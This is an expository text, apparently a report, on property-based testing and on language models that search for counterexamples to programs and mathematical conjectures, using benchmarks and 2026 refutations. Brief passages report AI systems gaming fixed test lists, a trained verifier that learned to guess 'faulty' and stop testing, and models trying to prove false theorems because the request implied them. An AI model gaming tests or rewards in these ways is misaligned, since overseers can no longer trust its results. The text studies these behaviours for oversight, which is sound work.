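Shorter lists are more likely to be sorted, which can hide the problem. If the lengths range evenly from 0 to 10, about a quarter of the lists are sorted, but 92% of those have at most two elements. A user who looks only at the number of passed tests will not notice that the program has hardly been tested on longer lists. Claessen and Hughes write that QuickCheck provides functions for observing the distribution of the test data.

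Sorting each list after generating it makes every input valid, but valid inputs may still be poor tests. If the generator draws the ten elements and the number k to search for from all 64-bit numbers, k almost never occurs in the list, and a program that always returns −1 will pass. If it draws them from 0 to 9, k occurs in 65% of the lists and more than once in 26%. The test can then also catch a program that returns a later match instead of the leftmost one.

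In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with search trees. One of the faults they studied appeared only when two separately generated keys were equal. Larger trees had a wider range of keys, so they needed more tests to reveal the fault. Keles and colleagues advise users to write generators that account for such relations, and not to assume that large inputs are better.

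Jing and colleagues planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries to build a benchmark in which finding a fault depends on the input generator. Generic random inputs would almost never trigger these faults, and the libraries' own tests missed them, but for each one, a generator based only on the documentation could find it within the normal number of tests. Language models that had to write the properties and generators found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults.

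### Random, exhaustive and coverage-guided generation

A tool can try all small inputs in order instead of drawing inputs at random. Schreiner's RISCAL, a tool for teaching logic, does this within limits that the user sets. In Schreiner's example, it ran a procedure for greatest common divisors on all 441 pairs of numbers from 0 to 20 in under a second. It reported 440 pairs as checked and one as inadmissible, because the precondition excludes (0, 0).

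Exhaustive generation finds shallow mistakes quickly. In *Advances in Property-Based Testing for αProlog*, Cheney, Momigliano and Pessina (2016) put a typo into the typing rules of a small programming language, so that a function's argument had to have the type of its result. Their checker immediately found a program that the rules accepted but that could not run, because it tried to take the first element of a number.

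A *coverage-guided* search records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and changes them slightly to make further inputs. This can help find the 64-bit value above, but only if the program compares it in stages. If the code checks eight bytes one after another, each correct byte leads to new code, and a tool that varies the right byte needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. If the code compares all 64 bits at once, coverage doesn't show any progress until the whole value is right.

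Keles and colleagues compared these approaches on programs with known faults. A method solved a task if it found a fault within 60 seconds in each of ten attempts. The Haskell experiments had 167 tasks, which used two kinds of search tree and two small programming languages. Generators written by hand for each precondition solved all of them, while random generators derived automatically from the data types solved 124.

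Among the exhaustive tools, LeanCheck solved 82% of the tasks and SmallCheck only 35%. SmallCheck moved on to larger trees much earlier, and only 1% of its first thousand trees were valid search trees, compared with 13% for LeanCheck. SmallCheck also depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of order, solving 17 more tasks when a property's numbers were listed before its trees instead of after them.

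Coverage guidance helped most when valid inputs were extremely rare. One set of tasks in the proof assistant Rocq concerned whether secret data could affect a machine's public output. Ordinary random generation produced almost no valid inputs for these tasks. Coverage-guided tools solved about 30 of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, but solved fewer than ten tasks in all ten attempts. The handwritten generator was again clearly the best.

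Coverage guidance comes from fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of inputs, often for hours or days, and usually checks only for crashes. A property-based test is normally short enough to run with a project's other tests and can detect wrong answers as well as crashes. The blog post *Property Testing Like AFL* objects that the 100 or so runs most property-based testing tools make by default are already a lot for a large, slow system, and that random inputs make results harder to reproduce.

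*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared property-based tests written by an AI agent with specialised fuzzers on several large programs over 12 hours. On two compilers and the database PostgreSQL, the property-based tests reached 73% to 85% as much code as the best fuzzer. On PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, they reached 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the fuzzers. On the compilers, the two fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes and the property-based tests found 4, with no crash in common. Most of the bugs the agent's tests found were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss.

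### Statements that a computer cannot run

According to notes from a course at Northeastern University, testing a theorem requires a way to run the statement and a way to generate inputs, and each is possible only for some theorems. Lean's testing tool, Plausible, also needs both. It can test "for all natural numbers i and j, i ≤ j" because it can sample natural numbers and decide whether i ≤ j for any given pair. Although there are infinitely many pairs, finding one where i > j is enough to refute the claim.

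A second quantifier inside a claim can make it impossible for a program to confirm a counterexample. One such claim is that for every n there are two primes greater than n that differ by 2. For a given n, a program can search for such a pair and stop when it finds one. If there were none, the program would search forever, so it could never report n as a counterexample. The definition of a continuous function causes a similar problem because it contains nested quantifiers over the real numbers.

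Most real numbers have no exact finite representation, and a program that can only approximate two real numbers may never determine whether they are equal. Replacing real numbers with floating-point numbers changes the claim being tested. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results, but this doesn't refute the associative law for real numbers. Exact fractions are safer because a computer can check them without rounding. For example, the claim that x² ≥ x for every real x fails at x = ½.

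Some definitions cannot be executed. For example, a mathematician can prove that every vector space has a basis without giving a method for finding one, and then define a function that uses "some basis" of a space. A proof assistant accepts such a function, but no program can calculate its values from the definition. RISCAL avoids these problems by limiting every type so that it can try every value for each quantifier. It then tests a finite version of the claim, which may fail only because of the limits.

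### Measured fault-finding power

Researchers usually evaluate a set of tests by making many small changes to a correct program, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates this with a function that returns the absolute value of x. A mutant replaces the condition x ≥ 0 with x = 0, so the function returns −5 for the input 5. A conventional unit test, which checks one chosen input, misses this if the input is 0. A property-based test that requires the result never to be negative detects the mutant the first time the test tries a positive number.

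The largest study of real projects is Ravi and Coblenz's *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (2025). They collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation tests on 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Property-based tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked membership in a collection were over 19 times as effective as the others.

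Despite these averages, a project may still need unit tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports that unit tests in the same study found 1,365 of the 1,610 detected mutants, while property-based tests found 467. Only property-based tests found the other 245 (15%). Unit tests found more mutants than property-based tests in 32 of the 40 projects. The per-test comparison also favours property-based tests because each one runs on many inputs.

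Longer runs detected few additional mutants. Ravi and Coblenz found that property-based tests caught 76% of the mutants they detected within the first 20 inputs, and Canedo gives a figure of 96% within 350. These percentages leave out mutants that the tests never detected, so they don't show that 350 inputs are enough. But they suggest that after a few hundred inputs, a new property or a better generator will usually help more than further runs.

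In projects like these, programmers decide which code gets which kind of test, so the two kinds may face different faults. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing automatically generated tests on the same Java programs. On one set of mutants, a suite with property-based tests detected 64.3%, while unit tests from the generator EvoSuite detected 55.6%. Both suites ran nearly the same code, so the better result came from checking it more thoroughly. On 57 other classes, the detection rates were practically equal, at 23.3% and 23.4%. Regression tests are meant to detect later changes to a program. Because the properties are derived from the program's present code, they can't show that this code is wrong.

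Canedo's own experiment shows how little property-based tests may add. Twelve sets of property-based tests for an air traffic control simulator found only three of 366 mutants that the handwritten tests had missed, whereas the handwritten tests found 64 that the property-based tests missed. Several properties took their expected values from the code they were testing. In one case, a mutant made the oval path of a waiting aircraft 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty function. After Canedo removed such dependencies, the tests detected 21 of the 46 mutants in that part of the program, up from 12. The experiment covered only one system, and one person wrote both kinds of test, but more random inputs could not have exposed an error that affected both sides of the comparison.

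### When to choose random testing

Property-based testing suits claims that a computer can check quickly on a given input and that, if false, would fail for a fair share of suitable inputs. Programs that transform data are good candidates, since there is often a simple relation between input and output to check, or a slower, correct program to compare against.

Property-based testing is particularly useful for checking code written by an AI system. If the system can see a fixed list of tests, it can write a program that gives the right answers only for those inputs. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that this is impossible when the testing tool generates the inputs at run time. The system can still exploit a property that is too weak.

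If valid inputs are rare, the tester should write a generator for them before running more tests. Coverage guidance is worth trying if writing one is too difficult and the branches the program takes show whether the search is making progress. When a random search finds nothing, the tester should record the generator, how many inputs were valid and how many were discarded, because the 3/n bound means little without this information.

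## Language models that search for counterexamples

A language model can read a claim, look for the weak point in the reasoning behind it, and propose a counterexample that targets that weakness. This counterexample can be much larger than any a model finder could reach by enumeration, or even an infinite structure. But nobody can say what the search covered. If a language model finds nothing, its search doesn't rule out every case up to some size, as a model finder's does, or put a limit on the failure rate, as random tests do.

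*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a counterexample aimed at a specific flaw in a program. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The faulty program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram, ignoring how much capacity is left over. A good counterexample therefore makes that item leave capacity unused. Suppose the limit is 9 kg, and there is one 7 kg item worth $8 and three 3 kg items worth $3 each. The program takes the 7 kg item, has no room for another, and returns $8, although the three 3 kg items fit exactly and are worth $9.

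### Breaking faulty programs

Sinha and colleagues built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 wrong submissions to Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model received the problem and the faulty program, and had to write code that prints a valid input on which the program gives a wrong answer. The researchers favoured submissions that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them. They also removed 58 programs that failed within a minute of random testing, and 21 that failed only on a planted constant, like the backdoor described earlier.

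In February 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, although it could solve about 48% of the problems, judging by its contest rating. Including a correct solution in the prompt raised o3-mini's score only from 8.6% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. *CodeHacker* (2026) notes that breaking a program in a contest is often no easier than solving the problem, because the attacker has to understand both the algorithm and its hidden assumptions.

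Sinha and colleagues also asked models to write a random search that compared the faulty program with a slow but simple solution. On average, 35% of attempts ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's simple solution was wrong. When the search could use the correct solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

Models have become much better at this since then. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,525 faulty programs from another contest site. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% of the easy programs and 67% of the hard ones, and the best model in the comparison broke 79% and 77%. Both had one attempt and could not run code. The hard programs had all passed the site's standard tests before a user broke them. The two best models of early 2025 broke about 4% of similar programs in REFUTE. The problems differ, and Deng and colleagues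 did not remove programs that random inputs could break, as REFUTE did. But that filter removed only a seventh of REFUTE's programs, so the lack of this filter is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The models also had to label each program as correct or faulty. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 24% of the hard faulty programs as correct, and the best model labeled 10% as correct.

Deng and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to judge whether programs are correct and to find inputs that break them. At first they rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by guessing "faulty", and it almost stopped running tests. They therefore made three quarters of the reward for rejecting a program depend on producing an input that breaks it. This training raised the share of faulty programs that the model broke from 41% to 63%.

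No comparable evidence exists for a verdict of "correct", so it could be rewarded only for agreeing with the official judge. On a set of harder contest problems, where a third of the programs were correct, 22% of the programs the model accepted were faulty. Penalising wrong acceptances reduced this to 19%, but it also reduced the share of correct programs the model recognised from 77% to 63%.

### False theorems

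A model asked to prove a theorem may assume that it is true, because the request implies it. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested this with theorems from mathematics competitions held that year. A language model wrote a false version of each theorem, an expert checked it, and the tested models were asked to prove it. Ideally, a model would disprove the false version and recover the original theorem, but models often tried to prove the false one, especially when they also struggled with the original problem. Several remedies helped, but none eliminated the behaviour. The tests used 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

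Lean would reject such a proof, but a failed attempt doesn't reveal that the theorem is false. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, therefore trained models to find a counterexample and prove in Lean that it works. This required a large supply of false statements, which they made from true theorems. Suppose a theorem has two hypotheses:

∀x (H₁(x) ∧ H₂(x) → C(x)).

If H₁ is necessary, dropping it leaves a false claim, and the model's task is to prove

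∃x (H₂(x) ∧ ¬C(x)).

For example, the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis, because the original theorem is true. If the dropped hypothesis was redundant, the remaining claim is still true and the task has no solution.

The system uses two small models. Qwen3 8B proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B writes the Lean proof. Lean's proof check provides a reliable training reward, but models that rarely succeed seldom receive it. Li and colleagues added a second reward, for proving a companion theorem about the dropped hypothesis. On 3,000 problems held out from a collection of 575,000, models trained with both rewards solved about 49% on the first attempt, compared with 43% for models trained with only the first reward.

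Li and colleagues also built three benchmarks. For-Counter consists of formal versions of examples from textbooks on counterexamples. Veri-Formalize contains unprovable statements that arose when software translated correct theorems into Lean. Veri-Reason contains steps, some possibly false, from a system's attempted proofs. The table shows how many problems each system solved within nine attempts.

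| Benchmark | Problems | Li and colleagues' system | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter | 1,058 | 302 | 224 |
| Veri-Reason | about 3,000 | 295 | 234 |
| Veri-Formalize | about 3,000 | 313 | 249 |

The other systems were Lean provers and general models from 2025, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The numbers also aren't miss rates, because the benchmarks contain errors and some of the problems may have no solution.

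Most of the improvement came from training the prover. Without training, the two models together solved 26% of the held-out problems on the first attempt. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 31%, while training only the prover raised it to 47%. The prover sometimes ignored a correct proposal and instead tried to prove that a wrong example of its own worked.

The system solved 21% of the problems in For-Counter at the first attempt and 28.5% within nine attempts. If every problem had a 21% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, nine attempts would solve 88%. The formula for independent random tests doesn't apply here because a model tends to solve the same problems each time and fail on the rest.

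### An error in the target

In October 2026 Li and colleagues corrected their formula for the task to the one above, with thanks to Terry Ding for spotting the error. Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Someone might write the target as

∃x (H(x) → C(x)),

which looks like a small variation on H(x) ∧ ¬C(x) but is its exact opposite for any given x. An implication is true whenever its hypothesis is false. If the claim is "every prime number is odd", then x = 4 satisfies this target because 4 isn't prime, and x = 3 satisfies it because 3 is odd. The only number that fails is 2, the actual counterexample. A model could therefore "disprove" almost any claim, true or false, by naming an irrelevant case.

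An example in the revised paper still has a faulty target, although of a different form. It concerns sequences of integers in which

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ − xₙ₋₂ + xₙ₋₃ − xₙ₋₄ for n ≥ 5,

with x₁₀ = −267, x₁₁ = 211 and x₁₂ = 375. Under these conditions x₁₄ = x₁₃ + 103, so the original theorem correctly states that if x₁₃ ≠ 420, then x₁₄ ≠ 523. Dropping the hypothesis about x₁₃ leaves the false claim that x₁₄ is never 523. The sequence that starts 211, 375, 420, 523 refutes it, because these values return at positions 11 to 14.

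However, the models' task was to find a sequence with x₁₄ ≠ 523, which is the claim's conclusion rather than its negation. The paper describes an answer with x₁₄ = 0 as an accurate counterexample, but the claim holds for that sequence. The answer also has x₁₃ = −103, which satisfies the dropped hypothesis, and no real counterexample can satisfy it.

This problem came from the held-out set, so some of the successes there may be ordinary examples instead of counterexamples. Lean can't catch the mistake, because a proof that such a sequence exists is valid. The revised paper reports the same results as the March version and doesn't mention a new run. For-Counter is less prone to this error because its problems came from textbooks rather than from dropped hypotheses.

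### Searching first and repairing afterwards

*CRAFT* deals with claims about machine learning and optimisation that a program can test. A language model first judges a claim true, false or uncertain and explains why. A separate program then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the model uses it to correct its verdict and repair the claim, and the program tests the repaired version. If the program finds nothing, the model may reconsider a verdict of "false".

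On a benchmark of 50 claims, this feedback improved or preserved the accuracy of all seven models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, went from 78% to 94%. The benchmark's 25 standard repairs all passed the second search. Passing doesn't prove a repaired claim or show that it is still useful. A repair could remove the counterexample by adding a hypothesis that excludes nearly every case.

*ExVerus* (2026) uses counterexamples to repair failed proofs in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A language model translates the failed proof into a query for an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic and arrays. The model may simplify the query, for instance by fixing an array's length, to reduce the solver's work. The solver then covers fewer cases, but the system can usually check any counterexample the solver finds. The model uses the counterexample to diagnose and repair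 the proof, and Verus checks the result. The average cost was $0.04 per task.

In both systems, a program confirms or performs the search, so a user can find out which cases it covered. The quality of that search limits how useful each system can be, because a language model's ability to explain counterexamples adds nothing if the program never finds one.

### Two long-open conjectures

In 2026 AI systems refuted conjectures that mathematicians had studied for decades. One was Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, Erdős used a square grid to obtain slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for every ε > 0,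 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

No single set of points can refute the unit distance conjecture, because the conjecture allows exceptions up to some unspecified n. A refutation needs a fixed ε > 0 and an infinite sequence of ever larger sets, where each set of n points has at least n^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI found such a sequence. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof.

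Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The new construction instead uses numbers from richer systems called number fields, with a more complicated field for each larger set. These fields contain many numbers of absolute value 1. Adding one of them to a point moves the point by exactly one unit, so each one creates many pairs of points one unit apart. In the shorter proof, a set built with parameter f has at most Aᶠ points, and twice its number of unit distances is at least Bᶠ, for constants B > A. Such a set with n points therefore has at least ½n^(log B / log A) unit distances, where the exponent is greater than 1 and doesn't depend on f.

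The exponent in the proof's explicit example exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the extra factor n^ε stays below 2 until n is greater than 2 raised to the power 10³⁷. Anyone who counted unit distances in sets small enough for a computer would have seen nothing suspicious. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, has since improved the construction, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

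Outside mathematicians checked this result by reading the proof, which OpenAI had sent them. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the relevant number theory and soon became convinced that the proof was correct. Another, Victor Wang, points out that the check went smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages, and that experts might have been less willing to work through a longer one.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another, in any number of dimensions. The original Hirsch conjecture set the limit at n − d steps for a polyhedron with n flat sides in d dimensions. A cube has n = 6 and d = 3, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. Mathematicians had already refuted the original version with individual polyhedra, but these exceeded the limit by at most 25%. In the polynomial version, the limit need only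 be some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d.

A polyhedron that exceeds one polynomial limit may still stay within a larger one, so this refutation also needs an infinite family of polyhedra whose longest routes eventually exceed every polynomial limit. OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on 24 November 2026. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the proof passed Lean's check, so people need to check only the formal statement.

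Some counterexamples are much easier to check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge posted is a single function, short enough for a social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes.

### From famous conjectures to routine checks

The unit-distance result is good evidence that a language model can find a counterexample where people have hardly looked. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. W. T. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman did try, but he used number fields of limited complexity, because the calculations become hard to control as the complexity grows. The AI model spent most of its recorded reasoning on possible counterexamples,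 according to Arul Shankar, and moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics.

This is useful for an overseer because asking a model to refute a claim takes little effort, even if everyone involved believes the claim. But we can't tell from a famous success how often such requests fail. Melanie Matchett Wood stresses that the result leaves out all the times AI systems claimed a proof and were wrong. Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, only some of which they solved. Someone who has to judge a particular lemma can't choose an easier one instead.

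The contest programs give a better idea of routine performance, because every program was known to be faulty. The best model missed 23% of the hard cases in a single attempt. These programs had short, precise problem statements, and the miss rate could be much higher or lower for a lemma in a new area of mathematics or a module in a large software system.

Checking a counterexample can also become the bottleneck. An input that breaks a program takes seconds to confirm, but an infinite family of point sets comes with a proof that the overseer has to check. Experts volunteer to check such proofs for famous conjectures, but they may not for an ordinary lemma. It therefore makes sense to first ask a model for a finite counterexample that a program can test, and to require a formal proof if the counterexample is infinite.

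A concrete counterexample is also more useful than an explanation of what might be wrong. Deng and colleagues had three programmers review 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Excluding programs that didn't compile, 72% of the correct diagnoses came with a working counterexample, compared with only 10% of the wrong or empty ones.

Language models work best alongside the other tools, looking for large or unusual cases that model finders and random tests would miss. If a language model finds no counterexample, the record should list the model, the prompt, the number of attempts and the tools the model could use. Further attempts with the same model may fail in the same way, and even a different model can make the same errors.

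## Confirming a reported counterexample

A reported counterexample may be wrong, so someone has to confirm it before rejecting the claim. They should first recompute the case independently of the tool that found it and check that it satisfies every hypothesis and violates the conclusion. Next, the kernel of a proof assistant should check a formal proof that the case refutes the statement. Finally, a person has to judge whether the case refutes what the author meant or only the formal version of it.

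### Reporting what Lean has accepted

*Lean Disprove* (2026) presents a command that AI coding agents can use to look for a counterexample to a Lean statement. The command works through a limited cycle of six phases. It analyses the statement, consults what is already known, and picks a method from a list that includes enumerating finite cases, random sampling and calling an outside SAT or SMT solver. It then searches for a counterexample, assembles a proof of the statement's negation, and reports one of three verdicts:

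- *Refuted* means that Lean has accepted the proof of the negation.
- *Witness uncertified* means that the search found a candidate but could not turn it into a proof that Lean accepts.
- *Inconclusive* means that the search found no candidate.

An uncertified candidate can be wrong because the outside program and Lean calculate differently. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If the statement is that a − b ≥ 0 for all natural numbers a and b, a script that uses ordinary integers will report a = 2 and b = 3 as a counterexample, but the Lean statement is true and no proof of its negation exists. In other cases the candidate is correct and only the proof is missing. An overseer would therefore reject some true claims by treating every uncertified candidate as a refutation, but would miss real counterexamples by ignoring them all.

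In a pilot benchmark, the command certified counterexamples that a decision procedure alone could not reach, and it never refuted a true statement. The second result is expected from the design, because a false refutation would have to pass the check by Lean's kernel. That result doesn't measure how many false statements the command fails to refute.

The AI system should not be free to choose which negation it proves. The faulty target in Li and colleagues' work shows how easily a formula meant to describe a counterexample can describe an ordinary example instead. *Checking disproofs with comparator* (Olšák, 2026) suggests a way to prevent this. For each theorem in a set of challenge problems, a program adds a second theorem stating that the first implies a contradiction. Anyone who thinks the original is false then has to prove this second theorem instead of writing their own negation.

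### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point, such as (x, y, z), and uses polynomials to calculate the coordinates of a new point. Its Jacobian determinant is a number calculated from the partial derivatives at each point, and its size measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume there. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

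In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions. He credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, which leaves P = −1/4, Q = 0 and R = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

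- P = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,
- Q = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,
- R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of both x and y leaves P unchanged and flips the signs of Q and R. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) therefore also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three points have the same image, the map has no inverse of any kind.

This calculation shows that the conclusion fails, but the hypothesis also needs checking. At (0, 0, 0) the partial derivatives of P, Q and R are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is −2. The conjecture requires the same value at every point, so testing a few points isn't enough. A computer algebra system can expand the determinant as a polynomial in x, y and z, and all terms except −2 cancel.

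*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) proves in Isabelle that the counterexample is correct. The paper defines polynomials and their derivatives from scratch and proves that these derivatives agree with the usual ones from calculus. It then proves that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the three points share an image. Some versions of the conjecture require a determinant of exactly 1, so the paper also multiplies P by −1/2, which makes the determinant 1, and the three points still share an image.

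Ramos and colleagues extend the result to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. This method doesn't extend it to lower dimensions, and their entry in Isabelle's proof archive doesn't cover the two-dimensional conjecture, which remains open. They wrote the proof with AI assistance, but Isabelle checked the final version.

This kind of check doesn't explain where the map came from. Mathew says in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that one can check that the result is correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

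### Five minutes with an unread proof

Most counterexamples in modern mathematics involve objects too complicated to check with fractions on paper. One answers a question of Alexander Grothendieck's about group schemes, which are roughly groups described by polynomial equations. Schoof (2017), in *Is a finite locally free group scheme killed by its order?*, starts from Lagrange's theorem, which implies that in a finite group with m elements, combining m copies of any element gives the identity. For example, an equilateral triangle has six symmetries, and repeating any of them six times returns the triangle to its original position. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes of order m.

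In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes receiving a 12-page counterexample from a colleague on 11 July 2026. OpenAI's model Sol had found it. Buzzard refused to read AI-generated mathematics in ordinary language and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, Claude Fable had produced a 1,076-line Lean file.

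Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can delete the files on a user's computer, so Buzzard first scanned the code for anything other than theorems. He then checked three things, as his post explains:

- Does the statement use only concepts from Mathlib, whose definitions mathematicians have already vetted?
- Does the statement claim that a counterexample exists?
- Does the proof compile?

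The check took under five minutes. It established that there is a group scheme of order 4 that 4 does not kill, meaning that combining an element with itself four times need not give the identity. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem.

Checking what a formal statement claims includes checking what it assumes. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalised the AI-written refutation of the unit-distance conjecture in under a week. Its Lean theorem stated only that the refutation follows from a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. The kernel had checked the implication, but a reader still had to trust the deep theorem. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used Sol to formalise the whole argument with no such assumption. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as much as Mathlib had accumulated in nine years.

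### Spurious counterexamples

A spurious counterexample is one that a tool or a person reports but that doesn't refute the intended claim. Some come from tools that approximate infinite types. A model finder that replaces the natural numbers with 0 to 5 may report 5 as a counterexample to the claim that every number has a larger one. Rechecking the case without the bound exposes the mistake, since 6 is larger than 5. Nitpick's mode for bounding hypotheses, described earlier, also risks producing spurious counterexamples.

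A mistake in the formal statement is harder to notice because the kernel accepts the refutation. Suppose someone means to say that subtracting 1 from an integer and then adding 1 gives the same integer, but writes (n − 1) + 1 = n for natural numbers in Lean. The intended claim is true, but the formal statement is false for n = 0, because Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0 in the natural numbers and the left side becomes 0 + 1 = 1.

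The Jacobian conjecture has a similar trap. It concerns number systems of characteristic zero, in which adding 1s together never gives 0. Without this condition, a single-variable example in arithmetic modulo 2 refutes it. The map x + x² has derivative 1 + 2x, which equals 1 because 2 is 0, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. An overseer who receives such a refutation should add the missing condition to the statement and run the search again, because only a counterexample that satisfies that condition bears on the conjecture.

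The claim can also change before anyone formalises it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an objection to a lemma in quantum information theory. The lemma contained a condition on the probability of failure, which was marked by a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to refer to the probability of success. The altered formula looked wrong and might well have had a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset manuscript.

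A counterexample can reveal a real mistake in a text even when the underlying mathematics is sound. Buzzard had two language models write an introduction to a standard theory and gave it to a company that was testing a formalisation tool. The tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The theory was correct, but the models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the error when he read the text. He found the counterexample much more useful than a complaint that the argument was hard to follow.

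### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes, with a proof in Lean. A day later J. L. Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, argued in a paper that the disproof was invalid. The dispute is over whether the groups in OpenAI's construction satisfy the conjecture's hypotheses.

Every group G has an associated algebra L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the two groups with four elements are the numbers 0 to 3 with addition modulo 4 and the pairs of bits with addition modulo 2. They have different structures, because adding any pair of bits to itself gives zero, whereas 1 + 1 = 2 in the first group. But both algebras amount to lists of four complex numbers, multiplied entry by entry.

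Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if a countable group G is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T). ICC means that every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹, where g ranges over G. Property (T) means, roughly, that whenever the group acts by rotations on a space, possibly infinite-dimensional, and almost fixes some vector, it also fixes some nonzero vector exactly. A counterexample needs a group with both properties and a different group that has the same algebra.

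OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) states that a model found the argument, people prepared the manuscript with its help, and the model then formalised the result. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Lean code contains no unproved steps.

Zhou (2026) explains the construction in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*. Each group combines an infinite abelian group D with another group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on how H acts on a probability space derived from D, but not on D's rule for addition. OpenAI's construction keeps H fixed and uses two versions of D. In one, adding any element to itself gives zero, while the other contains elements of order four, much as in the example with four elements. H has no elements of finite order other than the identity, so any element of order four in a combined group must lie in D. The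 two combined groups are therefore different, because only one has elements of order four.

梦晨 (Mengchen, 2026) gives the fullest account of Nielsen's objection, in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups is not ICC and lacks property (T). A central element, one that commutes with everything, has only itself as a conjugate, so any central element other than the identity would violate ICC. According to Nielsen, OpenAI's lemmas about ICC concern a transformed version of the group and don't directly cover its central elements. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean. The abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, concludes: "The conjecture remains open."

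If Nielsen is right, the explanation could be that the Lean definition of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's, that a proof about part of a group was credited to the whole group, or that the group in the code differs from the one in the manuscript. All three are reasonable to check because the Lean kernel doesn't rule them out.

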